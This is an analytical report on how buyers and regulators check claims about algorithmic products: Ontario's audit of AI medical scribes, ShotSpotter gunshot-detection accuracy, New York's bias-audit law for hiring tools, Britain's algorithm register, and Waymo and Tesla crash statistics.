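During the bidding, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, a provincial agency, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Spence's office ran no tests of its own but went through the evaluators' comments, which showed errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

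| Error | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed mental-health details in both recordings | 6 |

Some accounts say that six vendors left out information, not 17, because they count only those that did so in both recordings.

Accounts also differ on who ran the tests and when. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) puts the approvals in 2024. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, places the tests after the procurement and names the Ministry of Health as a tester instead of OntarioMD. The audit report places the tests within the bidding, with OntarioMD and Ontario Health as the judges, but gives no date. OntarioMD's slides show the procurement was still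 under way on 22 January 2025, with a list planned for March. The approvals therefore came in 2025, and the tests probably took place in late 2024 or early 2025.

Some of the invented details could have affected a patient's care. Notes included referrals to therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others contained the phrase "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, when neither had come up in the recording.

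Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product makes mistakes. A scribe that made a serious error in one consultation out of ten would still make none in two recordings 81% of the time. Since every vendor had the same recordings, the 12 wrong drugs may all come from one drug name that was hard to hear.

In one respect, though, the test was easier than real use. The vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but this might not have stopped them from choosing among several attempts. If any vendor did, its product is less reliable than its test notes suggest.

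Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors happened in testing and not in appointments with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That's true of these errors, but Supply Ontario approved the products after seeing them. Will Falk, a health consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that hallucinations in "2024-era scribes" were old news and that every serious user expects doctors to review the notes. Newer versions may well be better, but the audit can't show whether they are, because it covers only the notes that vendors submitted with their bids.

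Doctors do catch some errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe had once recorded that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and another time that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. He corrected both. Omissions were the most common fault in Ontario's test, and they are probably harder to catch because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. OntarioMD advised doctors to review every note, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had.

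### Passing without accurate notes

The evaluators' findings made little difference to the result because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points. Supply Ontario scored the vendors as follows, with percentages rounded:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
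| System security, including outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Presence in Ontario was worth almost eight times as much as accuracy. It included local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and headquarters location. A vendor could lose more points by asking for changes to the contract than by getting both notes completely wrong.

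No criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A vendor whose notes were so bad that it scored zero for accuracy, instead of the average 12, would still total 393 with average scores on everything else, 22 points above the pass mark of 371. If the same vendor had perfect notes but no presence in Ontario, it would gain 20 points for accuracy and lose 136, for a total of 277, and would fail by 94 points. A company with no presence in the province could qualify only with full marks on everything else, because Ontario presence was worth 159 of the 530 available points.

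A bidder could even score zero for accuracy, bias controls and all of system security, and still have 407 points within reach.

Governments often have reasons to favour local companies, and Ontario's may have wanted to build up a local industry. But a doctor who finds a scribe on a list of approved products is likely to assume that the approval was based on the software, not on where the company is based.

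### Declarations instead of documents

Supply Ontario also asked for evidence of security, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls work as intended. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted neither such a report nor an equivalent certificate. Five did not submit the required assessments of security threats and privacy risks. The rules let bidders give a date by which they would supply the documents. All the vendors declared that they maintained the necessary paperwork, and Supply Ontario relied mainly on those declarations.

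Yet Supply Ontario states on the list's official page, *Tender-20123*, that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A clinic reading that would reasonably assume that each listed company had provided one.

A vendor's claim to have a security certificate is one of the easiest to check, because the vendor either has the document or doesn't, but the certificate doesn't show whether a scribe writes accurate notes. The agency also accepted vendors' word that they kept patients' data in Canada. It asked them to describe their controls for bias but not to supply test results. If a scribe often misunderstands people with a particular accent, those patients will get worse notes, and two recordings are unlikely to reveal the problem.

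Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' self-reporting was the most important finding, ahead of the hallucinations. The reporters Giancola and Vescera later found, in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news*, that the website of ADGScribe, one of the approved products, carried testimonials from doctors who do not seem to exist, which also suggests that checking was light.

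### What Supply Ontario accepted and rejected

Spence made five recommendations about scribes and the purchase of AI. Supply Ontario rejected half of one, refusing to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future competitions. It argued that these already had appropriate weight when the first stage's mandatory requirements were counted together with the second stage's scored criteria. What weakens this argument is that the agency did not verify the first stage, but accepted vendors' own statements that they met the requirements.

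Supply Ontario did accept the other half, which was to set minimum scores. This could matter more than the weights. If vendors had needed 70% of the accuracy points, the same share as the overall pass mark, the average approved vendor would have failed, scoring 12 points when it needed 14.

The agency also agreed to require the results of bias tests in future AI purchases and to collect SOC 2 reports every year, which it said all its current scribe contracts already require. Supply Ontario was vaguer about two of Spence's other requests. It said it would "consider" mandatory live demonstrations and would look into whether, in future purchases, it was feasible to require software that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note.

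Live demonstrations are feasible. Canada Health Infoway used them to choose vendors for a national programme that offered up to 10,000 clinicians a funded one-year scribe licence, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Spence also pointed to England, where the National Health Service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as class I medical devices. However, manufacturers generally certify class I devices themselves.

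None of the recommendations called for new accuracy tests of the 20 approved products, and the current arrangement runs until April 2028. In January 2026, a few months before the audit was published, Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list, but only to new vendors, and it now has 29. The auditor general's office will check after two years, and again after five, whether the agency has done what it promised.

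### ShotSpotter: 97% or 13%?

ShotSpotter uses acoustic sensors around a city to detect and locate gunfire. When the sensors pick up a suspected shot, software classifies the sound and a company employee reviews it, usually in under a minute. If the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot, the company alerts the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, has said the system is 97% accurate. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) contrasts that figure with a critical report from Chicago.

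The company based the 97% on customers' error reports and counted an alert as correct if nobody complained about it. In 2021 Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy the company had hired, reviewed these records and confirmed the figure, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It also found no sign that the result depended on how readily customers reported errors. Because Edgeworth reproduced the figure from the company's records rather than replicating it independently, it could check the arithmetic and compare customers, but it couldn't find false alarms that no police force had reported.

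Police may have little reason to report most of them. Officers who arrive at an empty street often can't tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556. The report gives this as 9.1%, the share of all alerts. The share of alerts with a recorded outcome is 10.9%.

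According to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the inspector general's office concluded that the police data did not support calling ShotSpotter an effective tool for developing evidence of gun crime, and that poor record-keeping hindered proper analysis. This is more cautious than Campus Safety's summary that the report "says ShotSpotter is ineffective". SoundThinking objected in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. Both objections are fair, but they also apply to the 97% figure, which relies on what police forces chose to report.

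New York's figures show more clearly how the two percentages can be so far apart. In June 2024 the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, published New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. The city had paid the company $45.4 million by mid-2023. In June 2023, its police responded to 940 alerts:

| What the police found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
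| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Between 13% and 95% of the alerts were correct, depending on how many of the unconfirmed ones were real gunshots. The higher figure, which is close to the company's claim, would be right if all of them were. Nobody can work out the true figure from these records.

Lander has treated the lowest figure as the true one. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he said that false positives sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His own audit doesn't show this, because the 87% combines the 82% of alerts that police couldn't confirm with the 5% that they judged to be false.

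The police department complained, by contrast, that the number of confirmed shootings might be too low, because the records reflected only what officers found at the scene and evidence could turn up later. But the department did not track such cases, so it had no figure of its own. The standard for confirmation was not especially strict, since a video, an eyewitness or a 911 call reporting a shooting could be enough. Still, the police recorded no confirmation for 771 alerts in one month.

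Smart Cities Dive reports that the company, too, thought the audit had used the wrong measures. The police say the system is valuable because it gets officers to the scene sooner, where they can help victims. The auditors also tested this claim. In June 2023, officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Published data had suggested that ShotSpotter was five minutes faster, but the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. That could still matter to someone who is bleeding. However, police spent about 427 hours that month investigating alerts that they couldn't confirm or found to be false, even assuming only one officer responded to each.

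### A target that false alarms improve

New York's police had tried to hold the company to a standard. When they renewed the contract in 2021, they added a requirement that ShotSpotter detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered and locate it to within 25 metres. The monthly score came from this formula:

Score = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

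The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not there was a shooting, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in June 2022, ShotSpotter sent 133 alerts, missed 16 shootings and wrongly dismissed another five, which gave it a score of 86%. If it had sent 56 more alerts, all of them false, it would have scored 90% (189 out of 210) and met the target.

Counting only confirmed shootings would give a very different result. The highest monthly confirmation rate in the auditors' sample was 20%. If that rate held in Manhattan in June 2022, about 27 of the 133 alerts were confirmed shootings, and ShotSpotter detected 27 of 48 confirmed shootings, or 56%. Manhattan's actual rate that month may have been higher or lower.

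In the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in all five boroughs. The company had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where buildings and noise had caused problems, so detection may have improved. But the formula can't distinguish better detection from a greater willingness to send alerts.

### Terms that make a claim checkable

A better contract would first define how performance is measured, including what counts as a correct result, who decides, and what happens to cases that nobody can settle. A gunshot detection contract would need at least two targets, one for missed shootings and one for false alarms. The buyer could test for missed shootings by firing rounds at known times and places, and for false alarms by setting off fireworks. It could also pay an outside expert to listen to a random sample of the unconfirmed recordings. Texas addressed the same problem by requiring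 Pieces Technologies to explain its error figures.

The buyer should run the test before it commits, on material that vendors haven't seen and with its own staff present. Ontario met only part of this standard, because its vendors worked unobserved. A trial period, such as some schools had with Evolv's scanners, is not enough if nobody carries test weapons through them.

Checking a product after purchase requires access to its logs, including each output and the software version that produced it. The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because the hospital already had the scores. For a scribe, the most useful record would be the draft note alongside the version the doctor approved, since the differences would show how often doctors had to correct it. But Supply Ontario's criteria call for the software to destroy its notes once the doctor has moved them into the patient's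 record, which protects privacy but removes the drafts needed for this comparison. A buyer could keep a small sample with patients' consent. A similar conflict exists in New York, where the police don't know exactly where the gunshot sensors are. A privacy review had recommended that the company keep the locations secret.

Falk's point that scribes have changed since the test is a good argument for another clause requiring vendors to give notice of a new version and letting the buyer retest it. Ontario would need new recordings, because the vendors have already had the old ones.

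The contract should also let the buyer publish what it finds. Ontario's evaluators knew about the scribes' wrong drugs and missing details before the list took effect, but the numbers became widely known only after an audit. Public watchdogs in New York and Chicago can examine a police contract and publish the results, but a small clinic has no such watchdog, so it depends on what its contract allows.

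Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, tells US federal agencies to write contracts that let them regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system and that require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are more detailed. The version for high-risk systems requires the vendor to keep logs, provide technical documentation, state in an annex the system's accuracy and how to measure it, and submit to audits. The clauses are optional for public bodies, and they leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that wants money back for poor performance has to add that term itself.

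There is little evidence that buyers enforce such terms. New York's contract did entitle the city to a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if ShotSpotter missed the 90% target there in at least two months of a quarter. It provided no credit for false alarms. By the audit's monthly figures, Manhattan qualified for the credit in the second and third quarters of 2022. Even if ShotSpotter had failed in every quarter of a year, the credits would have totaled eight weeks' fees, or about 15% of the annual cost for that borough.

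In February 2025, Lander's office refused to register a renewal of the contract for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. The comptroller can reject a contract only on procedural grounds. The office found that the renewal included an extra one-year option that city rules did not permit, and that the police had signed it without the necessary legal approvals.

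## Compulsory publication: New York's hiring-tool audits and Britain's algorithm register

A contract can protect the buyer, but job applicants and benefit claimants have no contract with the company whose software assesses them. Some governments have therefore made the organisations that use such software publish information about it. New York City requires employers to post yearly bias audits of their hiring tools, and British government departments must list their algorithmic tools in a public register. Under both rules, the organisation itself decides whether a tool is covered, and hardly anyone checks what it has left out.

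### What New York requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation at any stage of hiring, such as a program that rates CVs. It doesn't cover software that looks for people who haven't applied.

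The city's rules narrow the audit requirement to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. An employer that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same program but gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's opinion does not.

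The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, but the auditor must not work for the vendor or the employer, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need the city's approval.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also post the date it began using the tool. It must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative process, though it doesn't have to offer one. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

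### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8.

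US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof. This rule of thumb is known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

Auditors have to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. They don't have to test whether the people the tool selects are good at the job. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, so a good audit result is not evidence for a vendor's claim that its software finds the best candidates.

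When a group is small, one person can change its ratio a lot. In a worked example in the city's rules, a tool advances 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had advanced one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. That avoids some meaningless figures, but it also leaves many audits with no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

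For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

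The 5% doesn't describe the city's employers in general. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers also added employers whose audits they already knew about to the list they sampled from, which probably raised the figure. But the students missed some audits, and emails to the employers turned up two more.

The study also doesn't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may have ignored the law, but it may also use no hiring software, or give the software too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how the employer makes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many others are breaking the law.

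Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law can therefore change what an employer does without producing an audit.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began and did not reply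 to the researchers. This is the evidence one would expect if employers were suppressing bad audits, but it does not prove that they are.

### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits instead of ratios. The earlier study had 13 different reports with about 30 ratios each, so even if only 2% of ratios are low, about half of such reports could contain at least one.

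Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. In the city's worked example, the tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.84, and the auditor leaves out another 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate would be 170 out of 640 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51.

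Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. The city sets no standards for test data, and some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, so their results were unrelated to the hiring tool.

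The rules let employers pool their data, so the real records in an audit may come from other companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such an audit how JetBlue's own use of the tool affects applicants.

The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding these documents because the city has no central collection. Some employers and auditors had also posted new audits at the same web addresses as the old ones, erasing the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place.

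### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller (not the city comptroller, who examined ShotSpotter) published an audit of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

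The 17 possible breaches may have involved fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their figures agree with DLA Piper's.

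Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published an audit, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed faults in the documents it read, but not how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The state's auditors tried to complain by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. A better phone line would help only a little, because most applicants cannot tell whether an employer used a tool without an audit, or how much weight the employer gave to the tool's score.

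The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mostly complaint-driven approach. The lack of evidence is a weak reason not to look for violations, because the department had hardly looked for them. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to research why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the possible breaches that the auditors had found.

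In 2026 the city passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The study may help the council decide what to change, but it does not check what employers are doing. The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said the latest annual list had a record number of tools, which is progress, but the list could still have large gaps.

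### Britain's register

Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and what risks it poses. The government launched the standard as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

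Britain's publication requirement is weaker than New York's. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, point out that the duty has no statutory basis, that nobody outside the organisation verifies the records, and that there is no penalty for failing to publish. Departments seeking approval for some high-risk spending must explain how they are meeting the duty, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection.

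Few public bodies took part at first. The register had fewer than ten records in 2022, and in late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted to the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms (quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*). But by early May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136, from 73 public bodies.

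Nobody knows how many tools are missing from the register. In *Working in the open*, the Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025, and says this gives "a full picture" of central government. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the target left out any they adopted after March 2025. It also left out arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that run services at some distance from ministers, and police forces don't have to publish records.

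The totals also don't show how many records contain test results, and Pi and colleagues don't report a figure. A long record can still leave out what a reader needs to judge the tool. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. In it, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before putting the tool into use. By 2025 the forces had put the project on hold, but they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record. Pi and colleagues learned about the hold from a report by Amnesty International.

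Australia, like Britain, has had trouble with such rules. It required government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI from February 2025, but a year later ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies had failed to make them easy to find or informative.

The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems, which Article 71 of the AI Act requires, would also cover private companies. In December 2025 Europe still had no register of AI in the private sector, according to Pi and colleagues. They expect the database's value to depend on how the EU implements it.

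### The case for publication

Supporters of these rules don't expect most people to read the documents. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the British government, found that members of the public wanted the information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. Amnesty did this when it used the register in its investigation of police algorithms.

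The OECD article also argues that sharing information about algorithmic tools during development would let outsiders spot some of the risks before anyone gets hurt. In 2020, for example, an algorithm for estimating British exam grades unfairly favoured pupils at private schools. Preparing a record may also help inside a department, because a named senior official has to make sure it is accurate.

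Publishing audits in New York was meant to help applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would lead employers to demand fairer ones from vendors. There is little sign of this so far. Trained students often couldn't find an audit in half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

The argument about experts has better support. Gerchick and colleagues discovered the random test data, and the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches, only because employers had published their audits. Publication helps people check the organisations that publish, even if the enforcement agency does little.

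It is much less useful for judging everyone else. Without a check for omissions, neither New York's audits nor Britain's records can show how many tools are in use or how the typical one performs. As in Project AIR, self-selection probably makes the published audits look better than the market as a whole. New York's law may even put honest employers at a disadvantage, because posting a low ratio invites a lawsuit while posting nothing carries little risk.

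China makes it much harder to stay off its register. Companies can't legally launch a public chatbot or recommendation service there without registering it, and some app stores require a registration number. The register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. But the public sees only basic details, such as the company's name and the algorithm's purpose, while the safety assessments go to the regulator. Pi and colleagues couldn't establish how thoroughly officials check those assessments. Developers of large models must also submit lists of blocked keywords, so the system controls speech as well as product safety.

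New York could make omissions visible, without requiring approval in advance, by having every employer above a certain size file a short statement each year. The statement would either link to the employer's audit or give the reason it doesn't need one. This would take employers little work, especially the 23 that had already told Wright and colleagues the law didn't apply to them. The city could then pick some of the employers at random and ask to see how they use their hiring software.

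## Driverless cars: safety claims checked against crash reports

A car crash is harder to hide than a skipped hiring audit in New York, because a serious crash may leave a police report, an insurance claim and an injured person with a lawyer. Companies with automated cars on American roads must also report many crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can compare a safety claim with what happened on the road. But outsiders also need to know how far the cars drove, and for that they mostly have to trust the company.

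The two best-known safety claims, from Waymo and Tesla, are about different kinds of system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's main figures therefore measure how safely a person and the software drive together.

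### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes the number of crashes, regardless of fault, per million miles its cars drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million such miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

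| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's percentages imply 80 airbag crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.29 per million miles, compared with about 437 crashes for human drivers over the same distance. The exact Poisson method is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in counts of random events. It shows that 80 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 63 to 100 over that distance, or 0.23 to 0.37 per million miles. Even the top of that range is 77% below the human rate.

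The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes. The same method gives a range of 85% to 99%, so the 95% is less precise than it looks.

These ranges account for chance but not for the choice of benchmark, which can matter more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix benchmark.

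Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rates for human drivers, which may make its advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

The result also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. In an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 57% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023).

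None of these changes removes Waymo's lead. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is less than a fifth of the local average for human drivers. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Tesla's figures

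Tesla publishes the miles driven per "major collision", which its cars mostly detect when an airbag or similar safety device goes off. In November 2025, it reported 715 major collisions in North America over more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). That is one every 5.1 million miles, about seven times as far as Tesla's figure of 699,000 miles for the average US vehicle. By mid-2026, Electrek was quoting 5.3 million miles for FSD and 660,000 for the average vehicle, a ratio of eight. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, November 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, put the company's claim at nine times.

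With 715 collisions, luck hardly matters. The range is one every 4.8 to 5.5 million miles. The trouble is with what Tesla compares.

Tesla takes its US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many of those crashes don't set off an airbag, so the average includes milder crashes than Tesla's own figure does. Tesla had earlier claimed that cars using FSD or its older Autopilot system went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. For an investigation by Reuters (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, recalculated that ratio counting only airbag crashes for both groups and got about three. The same correction would cut Tesla's mid-2026 ratio from eight to between two and three.

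FSD drivers also spend more of their miles on highways, where crashes are rarer. In November 2025, Tesla's benchmarks for human drivers were one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, according to *New Tesla FSD safety data* by Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University. About 36% of FSD miles were off the highway, according to Motorhead's account of Tesla's report. With that mix of roads, average drivers would have a major collision about every 880,000 miles, which is higher than the 699,000 miles Tesla used.

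Even these benchmarks are partly estimates. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company estimated the split from its own manually driven cars. It also used those cars to estimate minor collisions, so its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions than the average US driver isn't based on a count of minor collisions in other makers' cars.

Tesla itself calls a comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one. In February 2026, those with active safety features, such as automatic braking, went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). FSD's lead shrinks as the comparison gets closer:

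| Compared with | Miles between major collisions with FSD |
|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, mid-2026 | 8 times as many |
| Average US vehicle, November 2025 | 7.3 times |
| Average US vehicle, November 2025, with FSD's mix of roads | 5.8 times |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 2026 | 2.4 times |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, highways only, November 2025 | 1.8 times |

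Even the last two rows have other problems. Drivers can switch FSD off when the road gets difficult. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, and a badly wrecked car may never send its data. The comparison with the average US vehicle is also biased against Tesla in one way, because Tesla's sensors record crashes that police never hear about.

The figures would be hard to reconcile with supervised FSD being many times more dangerous than ordinary driving, so Koopman goes slightly too far in concluding that they reveal "nothing useful" about FSD's safety in practice. But a twofold safety advantage could easily come from drivers choosing to use FSD on easier miles. The figures also can't show how FSD would perform without supervision.

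The cars in Tesla's small robotaxi service crash about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's own benchmark, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). This comparison also depends on what counts as a crash, because robotaxi companies must report bumps that most human drivers never would.

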